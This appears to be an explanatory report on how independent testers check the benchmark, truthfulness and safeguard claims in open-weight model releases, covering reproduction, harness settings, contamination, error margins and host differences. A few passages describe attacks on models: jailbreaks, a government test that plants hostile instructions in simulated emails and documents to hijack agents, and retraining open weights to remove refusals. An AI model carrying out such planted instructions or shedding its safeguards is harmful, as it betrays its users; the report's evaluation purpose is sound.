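# How often self-reported reliability claims in open model releases survive independent checks

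## What open model releases claim and who checks them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. The largest models have a trillion or more. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights private, and outsiders can use the model only through an interface the developer controls. Developers publish test scores for new models of both kinds, but anyone with enough computing power can retest an open-weight model using the same weights the developer tested.

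A release normally includes the model's weights, a licence that sets the terms of use, and a release report in which the developer describes the model. Most developers post the weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The release report can be a paper, a blog post or a model card (a short document that sits beside the download), and it nearly always contains a table of scores. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025, users got the model's trillion parameters, a modified MIT licence that the programmer Simon Willison described as "not quite open source", and an announcement that the model had set a new state of the art on several tests. Developers usually don't release the training data, which makes some checks much harder than others.

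The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing office, independently tested GLM-5.2, a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without sending any queries to Z.ai. When a model is tested this way, its developer can't see the test questions, substitute a better version or refuse the tester access. The developer also can't withdraw the model afterwards, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts among the benefits of open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A second tester can therefore examine the same model a year later.

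Checkers have to make sure an open model is run correctly. CAISI, for instance, had to choose between the full version of GLM-5.2 and a compressed one that stores each number in fewer bits. It chose the compressed version because Z.ai seemed to serve that one to its own users. Checkers without suitable hardware rent access from a hosting company, so they also test the host's set-up along with the model.

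A developer's claim that an open model refuses harmful requests covers only the model as released. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and AISI says this is often easy.

### How to read a score table

Suppose a developer releases a model called Heron-1 with the table below. The model and all the numbers are invented.

| Test | Heron-1 | Best earlier open-weight model | Leading closed model |
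|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, % correct | 84 | 79 | 88 |
| Coding tasks, % solved | 71 | 66 | 75 |
| Factual questions answered falsely, % (lower is better) | 9 | 14 | 8 |
| Harmful requests refused, % | 97 | 93 | 98 |

The developer adds in small print that Heron-1 had four attempts at each coding task and that the figures for the other two models come from those models' own release reports.

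Each row is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The first row resembles a real benchmark called GPQA Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts in the field can answer but most other people can't. The second resembles another real benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, in which the model has to fix problems that users reported in public software projects, and automatic tests check whether each fix works.

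If an outsider ran the science questions and Heron-1 got 80% right, the reporting gap (the developer's score minus the independent one) would be four percentage points, or eight questions on a test the size of GPQA Diamond. Whether the claim survives that gap depends on the criterion the checker set beforehand.

The benchmark scores in a release's table come from a harness, the software that puts the questions to the model, reads its answers and scores them. In a newsletter post, Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, compared four public harnesses for GPQA Diamond. The benchmark's questions and answer options never change, but someone still has to write the instruction that goes with each question and set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. No two harnesses gave the model quite the same instruction, and their default temperatures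 ranged from 0 to 1.

For agents, meaning models that work through a task in many steps, the harness also includes the tools the model may use, the computer environment it works in, and a limit on time or text. Some harnesses also use a second model to grade the answers, and the choice of grader can change the score. So the 71% in the Heron-1 table comes from a particular harness with four attempts per task, while the 75% beside it may come from a single attempt in someone else's harness.

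Contamination is a separate problem. It occurs when test questions, their answers or close variants were in the training data, or when the model can reach them during the test. Re-running the test won't expose it, because a contaminated score can be repeatable and still measure memory instead of the skill readers think it measures. Many benchmarks are on the web, and developers train on enormous amounts of web text. An agent with a search tool may also find the answers online, so testers have to keep updating a list of blocked sites, as Epoch AI points out.

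The usual remedy is a held-out test, with questions that the developer has never had or that someone wrote after the model was trained. CAISI has one called PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language and then pass hidden tests. When the questions are secret, however, outsiders can't check them for errors or re-run the test, so readers have to trust the checker much as they have to trust the developer's score table.

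A leaderboard ranks models by their scores, often on several benchmarks. The Intelligence Index from the company Artificial Analysis combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka lists the category scores for one model, Mistral Large 4: 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. The model's overall score is 26.0, which is not very close to its score in any category.

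Some leaderboard scores are also self-reported. Epoch AI says its benchmarking page mixes developers' results, third parties' results and its own. LLM Stats, a leaderboard operator, says most of its rivals republish figures from model cards. It has a motive for saying so, since it advertises that it runs the tests itself, but the warning is sound because republishing a developer's result doesn't independently check it.

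### Four kinds of claim

The first two rows of the Heron-1 table are capability claims, which state the share of a set of tasks the model completed. The third row is a truthfulness claim. Such claims need careful wording because "hallucination rate" may refer to either false answers to factual questions or statements that a supplied document doesn't support.

The fourth row covers refusal and safeguards. Besides claiming that a model declines plainly harmful requests, a developer may claim that it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals, or that an agent resists hijacking. CAISI's private hijacking test plants hostile instructions in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents, and records whether the agent carries them out. Some developers also supply and make claims about a guard model, a separate model that classifies requests or answers as safe or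 unsafe. Others publish no safeguard results, which leaves checkers with no claim to test.

Developers also make claims about how their models rank against others. Z.ai wrote that "on standard coding benchmarks, GLM-5.2 is the strongest open-source model", and placed its general level between two versions of Anthropic's closed model Claude. The most common claim of this kind is "state of the art". Such a claim depends on the scores of every model in the comparison, so an error in another model's score can make it false.

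Strictly speaking, only truthfulness and safeguard claims are reliability claims, meaning claims that a model can be depended on. An 84% score on science questions means that the model got about one question in six wrong, but users can't tell from the score which questions to watch for. If the developer adds that users can rely on the model's science answers, that is a reliability claim, but the score is weak evidence for it. A model's rank is even weaker evidence of dependability, since the best model available may still be a poor one.

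Evidence about capability scores is still useful here. There is far more of it, because most developers publish capability tests and most outsiders rerun them. Capability and reliability scores can also go wrong in largely the same ways. A favourable harness, a leaked test or a quietly dropped result can inflate a refusal rate just as it can inflate a coding score.

The analogy has a weak point, because nobody is trying to make a model fail its science questions, whereas a safeguard has to hold against people who keep looking for a prompt that breaks it. A good record on capability scores would be evidence of a developer's honesty and competence, but much weaker evidence that the safeguards hold.

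### The checkers and their interests

Developers have a financial interest in reporting good results. Z.ai was valued at about $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by mid-July, according to CAISI, it was worth about $65 billion. The people who check developers' claims also have interests, though fewer readers look for them.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the US Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in 2025, and is now listed on NIST's page as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. Its published assessments of open-weight models use the name CAISI. Its staff can run open weights privately, compare them with closed models whose developers have switched off some safeguards for the comparison, and use tests that no developer has seen.

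The office's mandate is less neutral than its methods. It includes assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards, and the open-weight models in its recent assessments are Chinese. This could bias the office toward finding Chinese models unsafe or toward finding them alarmingly strong.

Politics also affects what CAISI publishes, and unpublished checks can't be counted when measuring how often claims survive. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing model assessments in June 2026. The stop can't have been complete, since the GLM-5.2 assessment is dated July, as is NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a joint test of a newer Moonshot model. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to the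 Commerce Secretary to ask why CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on censorship in Chinese models. By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the office had stopped publishing its research and was reporting informally to the White House. Critics quoted in that article feared that officials might soften findings to suit the industry.

The British institute, AISI, has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, while its American counterpart has a regular budget of $10 million. AISI tests leading closed models before their release, which few other outsiders can do. It gets this access by working closely with the companies, and several of its senior people came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Relying on the companies for access gives it some reason to be tactful, though this is less of a worry for open-weight models, which it can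 test without permission. Its published comparison of open and closed models covers only cyber capabilities, and AISI says its set-up probably understates the open models' capabilities slightly because it didn't tune the tests to them.

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that runs benchmarks under settings it documents and keeps the same across models. It treats its own runs as a strong estimate of a model's true accuracy, which is sensible but means that all other harnesses are judged against one. Most of its money comes from donors, chiefly the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, which granted it about $22.7 million in October 2026 and is also Transformer's main backer.

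FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, is the awkward case. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI, which releases both open-weight and closed models, paid for the problems, owns them and can see all the solutions except those in a 50-question holdout set. Epoch AI has since conceded that it disclosed the funding badly and that the arrangement reduced confidence in OpenAI's results on the test. It has promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks.

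Commercial evaluators cover more models, and faster. In its *FAQ*, Artificial Analysis describes itself as an independent benchmarking company that also offers custom benchmarking and advice. One of its founders said in an interview with the podcast Latent Space that customers can't pay for better results. That may well be true, but outside readers can't verify it.

Visitors to LMArena's site see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. According to Contrary Research's *LMArena*, the project started as an academic side project at Berkeley and is now a company with $100 million in funding. The votes record what people prefer, and people can prefer a wrong answer.

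Universities and volunteers supply much of the benchmarks and software used to test models. Researchers at New York University wrote GPQA, and EleutherAI, which began as a volunteer collective, maintains one of the four harnesses that Epoch AI compared. Open weights also let academics examine a model's internals to study how it arrives at an answer. But academics lack money, and *Benchmarking Costs Climb* describes how academic labs and startups are being shut out by the expense of testing reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Academics are also biased toward reporting failures, since a famous model's failure makes a better paper than confirmation that its reported scores were right.

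These groups cannot see all of a training set that a developer keeps private, and they do not pick models at random. Hugging Face hosts more than three million public models, according to *Open source*, from the news digest AIAIAI.FYI. AISI's comparison covered two, which it chose because they were candidates to lead the field. Most of the checked claims come from prominent developers who could expect outside scrutiny.

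A checker does best to take the questions about a new release in order, because an early failure can make the later ones pointless. The checker first decides what would count as a claim surviving, then tries to reproduce the published score, finds out whether the model had already seen the test questions, and looks for results that should be in the table but aren't. Claims of first place come next, because they depend on these checks for every model in the ranking. Truthfulness and safeguards come last and take the most work, because testers agree less about what to measure. The checker can then estimate how often claims survive and how far a safety argument can rely on one.

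## Deciding what would count as a claim surviving

Suppose the developer of Heron-1, the invented model from the score table above, describes its 84% on science questions by saying it "answers expert-level science questions reliably". No test result could prove that claim wrong, because the developer never said how often a reliable model has to be right. A checker who got 84% could say the claim had survived, and so could one who got 70%. Checkers therefore have to rewrite the claim so that some results would count against it. They should do this before running the test, since anyone who has seen the result will be tempted to pick a criterion that gives the verdict they expected.

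### Turning a sentence into a test

A testable claim specifies the model, benchmark, settings, metric, comparison and date. A checker might specify these for Heron-1 as follows (the details are invented too).

| What to fix | Developer's sentence | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Heron-1 | The uncompressed weights posted on 3 March 2026, on the checker's own servers |
| Benchmark | "Expert-level science questions" | GPQA Diamond, all 198 questions |
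| Settings | Not given | The developer's prompt, temperature 1.0, at most 32,000 tokens (word pieces) per answer |
| Metric | "Reliably" | Share of questions right at the first attempt, averaged over ten runs |
| Comparison | None | The published 84%, allowing a shortfall of up to 3 points |
| Date | None | April 2026, with the harness as it stood on 1 April |

Two hosting companies may serve the same model with different compression or length limits, so the model's name doesn't fully identify what was tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends in *Best Practice* (2026) that outside evaluators record the model version, the host, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. The test date also matters, because hosts fix bugs and maintainers change the test code.

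Benchmark names are also imprecise. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) trace a 0.994 score for GPT-5 "on MATH" to Artificial Analysis's figure for MATH-500, one of a family of tests. Developers sometimes leave questions out. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI attributes to infrastructure trouble.

The settings have to include the scoring rule. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) rescored one model's answers to a set of school mathematics problems, changing only the rule that picks the final answer out of the text, and the score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. That was one model on one benchmark, but few real differences between rival models are close to that large.

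Checkers often can't find all the settings they need to re-run a test. Reuel and colleagues gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one necessary setting. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, they had scores from both the developer and an outsider. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers' records contained none. The true figure for developers is probably a little above zero, because software collected many of these records and may have missed settings listed in an appendix. If the developer won't supply a missing setting, the checker should record the claim as untestable rather than as surviving or failing.

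The International Network also counts preregistration as best practice, meaning that testers write down and approve their experiments before they start work with the model. It tells them to adjust prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results on a separate set, typically 20–30% of the total. That is sound advice for a large benchmark, but it would leave only 40 to 60 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions for the final score. A checker who uses the developer's settings has nothing to adjust and can use all 198 for the final score.

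The same guidance suggests comparing early results with the developer's scores to catch a badly configured server. This is useful but a little risky, because a checker who looks for faults only when the score is low, and stops when it matches, will tend to end up at the developer's number. The plan should therefore list the faults to look for, and the checker should go through the list whatever the score.

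### Four checks

After settling the wording, the checker has to decide how demanding the test should be. The four checks below are ordered from weakest to strongest.

1. Reproduction: the score comes back when someone else runs the same model on the same questions under the developer's settings.
2. New set-up: the score holds with another reasonable prompt, harness or host.
3. Held-out questions: the score holds on questions that the developer never had.
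4. Changed conditions: the behaviour holds when the situation differs from the test, or when someone is trying to make the model fail.

If a score reproduces, the developer probably measured it correctly, and Epoch AI found that developers' GPQA Diamond scores match independent runs. The new set-up check tests whether a score depends on one particular arrangement. When Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, the GPQA Diamond scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain. Agent scores are much more sensitive to set-up. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness moved Kimi K2 Thinking's score by up to 15%, so a coding score is hard to interpret if the harness isn't named. A "reasonable" set-up should be one that a user might choose and that lets the model finish its answers.

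Heron-1 could pass reproduction and still fail on held-out questions. Suppose the checker runs the 198 published questions ten times under the developer's settings and gets an average of 83.5%, so the score reproduces. The checker then pays scientists to write 200 new questions of the same kind, and Heron-1 gets 68% of them right. To test whether the new questions are harder, the checker gives both sets to several other models, and each model scores about the same on both. Contamination is then the most likely explanation. The developer did measure 84%, but a user with a new science question should expect accuracy closer to 68%.

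Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found a real case of this kind among small open-weight mathematics models. Developers had reported that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, greatly improved scores on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest. The gains shrank under a standard set-up, and most of these models did markedly worse on the 2025 contest. A harder exam could also explain the drop, but models trained on worked solutions held up better, which suggests overfitting. Held-out tests may soon be easier for outsiders to get. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme to test leading models on datasets that developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*.

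The changed-conditions check comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by "reliable". *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment by Princeton researchers on draft NIST guidance, calls accuracy "necessary but insufficient". It draws on twelve reliability metrics that the researchers applied to 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs. For a safeguard, average performance is the wrong measure, because one working jailbreak is enough to defeat it. The checker would instead decide in advance how many people will attack the model, for how long, and how many successful attacks would make the claim fail.

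Running the checks in order also makes a low score easier to diagnose. If a checker skips reproduction and gets a low score on new questions, the cause could be contamination or a broken harness.

### How large a gap chance can produce

A model's score on a limited set of questions is partly luck. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the one the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n) for a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly.

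Suppose a developer claims 75% on a 198-question test and a checker finds 70%, which is about 149 right answers against 139.

- The standard error of the developer's score is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 198), or about 3.1 points.
- The standard error of the checker's score is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 198), or about 3.3 points.
- The standard error of the difference is √(3.1² + 3.3²), or about 4.5 points.
- The gap divided by its standard error, called z, is 5/4.5, or about 1.1.

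By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant if z is above 1.96, because chance alone produces a gap that large only 5% of the time. Chance produces a z of 1.1 or more about a quarter of the time, so the checker can't say that the developer overstated the score.

A larger test could settle the matter. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning that a real gap of the stated size would come out as significant in 80% of tests. For a drop from 75% to 70%, the number of questions needed in each run is

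n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250.

This treats the two runs as independent, as if each used different questions. With 198 questions, the power is about 20%, so the checker would miss a real 5-point overstatement about four times out of five.

If a checker asks each of the 198 questions ten times, the 1,980 answers are not all independent. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, warns that treating repeated answers as independent understates the standard error. Related questions cause the same problem. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

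But full benchmarks are expensive to run, which gives checkers a reason to run only part of one. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested several ways of choosing a small subset. With ten questions, no method could consistently rank two models correctly when their scores on the full MMLU-Pro benchmark were 3.5 points apart. Ranking similar models often took 250 questions, and with that many, random selection did about as well as the more sophisticated methods. Measuring the size of the gap between two models takes more questions than ranking them.

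### Noise between runs and noise from the questions

The standard error above combines what Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and data noise arises because the benchmark's writers could have chosen other, equally good questions.

Only prediction noise matters for reproduction, since both runs use the same questions. Wang compares this to a driving theory test where candidates only have to know a public set of questions. A claim that Heron-1 is good at science also covers questions it hasn't been asked, so both kinds of noise matter.

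*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) builds the same distinction into a statistical model for NIST. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the work, calls accuracy on the fixed set of questions benchmark accuracy, and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions generalized accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, the simple formula's margin of error was much too wide for benchmark accuracy, so a checker who uses it to judge a reproduction will accept gaps that chance doesn't explain.

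One of Miller's examples shows how much repeated runs help. It assumes that difficulty is spread evenly, from questions the model never gets right to questions it always does. On that assumption, the standard errors for a 198-question test, in percentage points, are:

| | One answer per question | Ten answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Noise between runs only | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Both kinds of noise | 3.6 | 2.2 |

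More runs can reduce the top row almost to zero, but the bottom row won't fall below about 2 points without more questions. Lowering the temperature would also make the answers vary less, but Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour being tested.

The noise between runs can be large on a small benchmark. AIME has 30 questions a year, so each is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed (the number that determines the sequence of random choices), and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on the smallest tests. They recommend at least ten runs. More runs reduce the noise in a checker's result, but not in the developer's original score. DeepSeek averaged 64 runs for its AIME score, while some other developers in the same study reported a single run.

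### Comparing the runs question by question

A checker who has the developer's result for every question can compare the two runs question by question, which is more precise than comparing their averages. Both runs use the same questions, so most of the data noise cancels out, and the difference between their scores depends only on the questions where they disagree.

If the two runs in the earlier example, with 149 and 139 right answers, agree on 178 questions, then the developer's run got 15 of the other 20 right and the checker's got 5. The paired standard error is √((d − g²)/n), where d is the share of questions on which the runs disagree, g is the gap between their scores, and n is the number of questions. Here it is about 2.2 points, half the earlier figure, and z is about 2.3. The same 5-point gap is now significant, so the two set-ups probably differ in some way that affects the score.

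The gain can be even larger when the checker also averages repeated answers. Wang's example is HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. For a significant result, two typical models have to be 11 points apart when the checker compares their average scores, 8 points apart with pairing, and only 2 to 4 points apart when the checker both pairs and averages repeated answers.

Developers seldom publish the question-by-question results this requires. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none came with such results for the tasks it was based on. Open weights partly make up for this, because the checker can repeat the developer's run 20 times and see whether the published score falls within the range of results. If it is well above all 20, luck is unlikely to explain it.

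### Stating a margin beforehand

Checkers often report that a score held up by saying they found "no significant difference", but this doesn't confirm the claim, because the test may have been too small to detect one. On a 30-question exam, a developer's 24 right answers and a checker's 18 give a z of about 1.7, so even a 20-point shortfall wouldn't be significant. If that counted as survival, claims would survive most often when the checks were smallest and least careful.

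An equivalence test instead fails a claim unless the evidence supports it. Before testing, the checker states a margin, the largest gap that would still count as a match. The checker then calculates a 90% confidence interval (the measured gap plus or minus 1.645 standard errors) and passes the claim only if the whole interval is inside the margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a stricter 95% interval. If only a shortfall matters, as is usually the case with a developer's claim, the checker can ignore the end of the interval where the model did better than claimed.

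In the case of 75% claimed and 70% found, the unpaired interval for the shortfall runs from −2.4 to 12.4 points. With a margin of 3 points, the claim hasn't survived, because the shortfall could be 12 points. It hasn't failed either, because a claim fails when the whole interval lies beyond the margin, and here the shortfall could be zero. The checker should report the result as "undecided".

Even if the checker had also found 75%, the interval would have stretched about 7 points each way, too wide for the 3-point margin. With ten runs by each side, and under Miller's assumption about difficulty, the interval for reproduction would shrink to about 2 points each way, which is inside the margin. On 198 new questions, it would still be about 5 points each way. With a benchmark of this size, a checker can therefore confirm that a score reproduces, but can't confirm to within 3 points that the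 model's ability extends to other questions.

The number of questions needed rises quickly as the margin tightens. For a compressed model and its original, Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points on GPQA takes 749 questions with pairing and 7,233 without. Both figures are too low for the 80% power Singh intends, because the formula allows for the estimate to cross only one end of the margin. When the models are truly equal, it can cross either end. The real power is about 60%, and reaching 80% would take nearly 40% more questions.

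The margin should depend on what the claim is for. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* advises basing the margin on something substantive, such as a known level of noise, rather than choosing a round number. Heron-1 leads the best earlier open-weight model by 5 points on science, so a margin of 5 or more would let the claim survive even if the lead disappeared.

A statistically significant difference can also fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) tested models on logic puzzles in English and Korean, with a margin of 10 points. Paired tests found a significant difference between the languages for four models, but none was larger than 4.8 points, so all four passed as performing equivalently in both. That conclusion is fair because the paper matched the margin to its bands of puzzle difficulty, but the same margin would be far too wide for most claims in a release report.

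Scores close to 100%, which are common for refusals, need a different calculation. If Heron-1 refused all 200 harmful requests in a test, the formula would give a standard error of zero, as though the result were certain. A standard rule of thumb is that when n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, or 1.5% in this case. That limit applies only to requests like those in the test, not to jailbreaks.

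## Re-running the published score

Once the criterion is fixed, the checker can start by trying to reproduce the published score, which is the weakest of the four checks. Open weights make this possible in principle, but most published scores come with too little information for anyone to repeat the run.

MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, accounts for about a twentieth of the results that Reuel and colleagues collected. They checked each of its 5,079 results for only two settings, the temperature and the maximum answer length. At least one was missing from 4,975 results, or 98%. For agent benchmarks, they also looked for the agent's plan and the limits on its run, and no record in the collection had either. Even the 104 MMLU-Pro results with both settings may not be repeatable, since the check didn't cover the seed or the hardware.

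Some developers publish more of their settings. For Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's product site Kimi lists the temperature, the context length (how much text the model can take in at once) and, for most tests, the answer limit or the number of runs. But Moonshot measured the model's SWE-bench scores with a harness it developed internally, so an outsider who copies every published setting still has to guess at the software.

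### The order of work

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April 2026 and used nearly the same procedure for GLM-5.2 that summer. Others can use this procedure too.

1. Obtain the exact weights. Download the developer's own files and record which version they are.
2. Choose the numerical precision, meaning how many bits to use for each of the model's numbers.
3. Serve the model, which means loading it onto suitable processors (GPUs) with software that passes it questions and returns its answers.
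4. Copy the developer's settings. CAISI copied the context length, answer limit, temperature, system prompt (the model's standing instructions), amount of thinking and treatment of earlier reasoning. It also copied top-p, which restricts the model to its likelier next words.
5. Reproduce one easy published score, called an anchor.
6. Run the other tests only when the anchor matches.

Re-running a published score is harder than it looks. In Reuel and colleagues' collection, "Llama 3.2" has two MMLU-Pro scores, 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from the nonprofit Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two may well have tested different models.

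At the second step, CAISI chose the compressed version of GLM-5.2, which stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16. If Z.ai measured its published scores at 16 bits, the compression could make CAISI's scores lower, so CAISI used its anchor scores to check for that too.

Copying the settings matters even when they look trivial. Z.ai supplies a prompt for mathematics tests that asks for an explanation, an exact final answer and a confidence score. GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99% on CAISI's three mathematics tests with the prompt and 5 to 10 points lower without it, so leaving it out at least doubled the errors. CAISI doesn't explain the effect. The prompt may improve the model's reasoning, or it may only make the answer easier for the harness to find.

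CAISI's mathematics scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro are the same in both reports, so CAISI apparently gave Z.ai's prompt to GLM-5.2 but not to DeepSeek. That is the right way to reproduce Z.ai's score, but a questionable way to rank the two models.

### What an anchor can and can't catch

A good anchor is simple to run, and GPQA Diamond is a natural choice because the harness only has to present a four-option question and read the letter the model answers with. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA Diamond score for V4 Pro and Z.ai's published GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026 scores for GLM-5.2.

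If the anchor comes out low, the checker should suspect their own server before the developer. Once it matches the published score, a faulty server is an unlikely explanation for low scores on other tests. This makes CAISI's less flattering results for both models, on tests their developers hadn't reported, more credible.

Re-running a published score can still miss small faults. CAISI gives a standard error of 2.0 points for GLM-5.2's GPQA Diamond score. Part of that error comes from the choice of questions, which doesn't affect a re-run, but compression that lowered the score by a point or so could easily go unnoticed. CAISI also doesn't say how close a score had to be to count as reproduced. And because GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test that doesn't involve tools, anyone checking agent scores also needs to re-run a published score from a test that does.

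### What moves a score

When the developer hasn't published a setting, the checker has to guess it, and some guesses affect the score far more than others. In an early example, Meta's LLaMA 65B had two published scores on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 63.7 and 48.8 and attributes the difference to the harness.

The table below gives some of the largest effects that testers have reported. Typical effects are smaller.

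| What changed | Model and test | Change, in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | Nine small reasoning models on mathematics | Up to 15 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | The same nine models | Up to 8 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Computing cluster | Open-RS 1.5B on AIME 2024 | Up to 8 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Agent harness | GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11 | Epoch AI |
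| Interface to the model | MiniMax's model on tau-bench | 23 | MiniMax, cited by Epoch AI |

The last row uses Tau-bench, which tests an agent in conversation with a simulated user played by a second model. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, found that its model did far better through its own interface than through the standard one that most hosts offer. A checker who chose the standard interface for convenience would have seen a large shortfall and might well have blamed the developer.

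The first three rows come mostly from small tests, so some of the variation is probably noise. GPQA Diamond scores vary less. The 6-point spread in Epoch AI's gpt-oss scores was about the same as the spread across repeated runs of a single set-up.

Setting the limit on answer length too low can only lower a model's score, because the harness normally marks a question wrong if a reasoning model is cut off before it reaches an answer. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA Diamond, but that several hosts don't allow that many. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, answers that came close to a limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong.

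The rule for reading answers also affects the score, as Singh's rescoring of school mathematics showed. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend software that compares answers as mathematical expressions, so that both 0.5 and 1/2 are accepted. A harness that compares characters would reject one of them.

Agents add a budget to the list of settings. CAISI limits each one by "weighted tokens", which count the agent's output in full, each distinct piece of input at 23%, and all input, including repeats, at 2%. Repeats add up because an agent rereads the conversation at every step. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens and reads 400,000 distinct ones, but takes in 15 million counting repeats. It has used

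100,000 + 0.23 × 400,000 + 0.02 × 15,000,000 = 492,000

weighted tokens, just under the 500,000 that CAISI allows for a SWE-bench Verified task. A developer who allowed twice as much could honestly report a higher score.

CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', and thinks this is probably due to its system prompt, harness and budget. So its 75% score for GLM-5.2 can't refute a higher one from someone else. Epoch AI suggests using a standard harness to compare models and a leading commercial one, such as Claude Code, to measure how much a model can do. Neither will reproduce a developer's score unless the developer used the same harness.

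### The company that hosts the model

The same model can score very differently on different hosts. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 AIME 32 times on each host, with reasoning effort set to "high". *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists the median scores. Six hosts got 93.3%, Parasail 90.0%, Groq 86.7%, Amazon 83.3% and Microsoft's Azure 80.0%. CompactifAI, which sells highly compressed versions of open models, got 36.7%.

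Leaving out the compressed model, the scores differ by up to four questions in thirty, too much for chance to explain over 32 runs. Azure scored low because its old serving software ignored the reasoning setting and ran every request at medium effort. Microsoft fixed this, and by 20 August Azure and Groq had both reached 93.3%, while Amazon was at 80.0%. In its own comparison of hosts, Epoch AI found a similar fault with Amazon's service when using it through the reseller OpenRouter. The effort setting didn't get through correctly, and gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels.

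Epoch AI also found hosts that returned empty or truncated answers, allowed shorter answers than they advertised, or rejected requests because of heavy traffic. Its comparison probably overstates how much these errors would lower the score in a careful benchmark run, because it counted requests that still failed after retries as wrong answers. Epoch AI normally resolves such errors before publishing a score. Hosts did noticeably worse with the new GLM-4.6 than with the more established Qwen3, which is a problem because people most want independent scores in the weeks after a release.

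Developers have started to offer tools for checking hosts. OpenAI publishes a compatibility test that hosts can run. It covers tool calls, which Willison considers especially easy to set up incorrectly. Moonshot runs a "vendor verifier" for choosing accurate hosts, and recommends its own service to anyone trying to reproduce its scores.

The developer's service is a useful reference, but a checker who relies on it loses much of the benefit of open weights, because the developer again controls the model and can see the questions. A sensible compromise is to use the service only for the anchor, whose questions are already public. If the checker's own copy of the model gets the same anchor score, the checker can run the private tests on that copy.

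### Re-testing gains from reasoning training

Some claims are about an improvement rather than a single score, such as the reinforcement learning gains that shrank when Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested them. An improvement is the difference between two scores, so it can disappear if either score was wrong or if the two runs used different settings.

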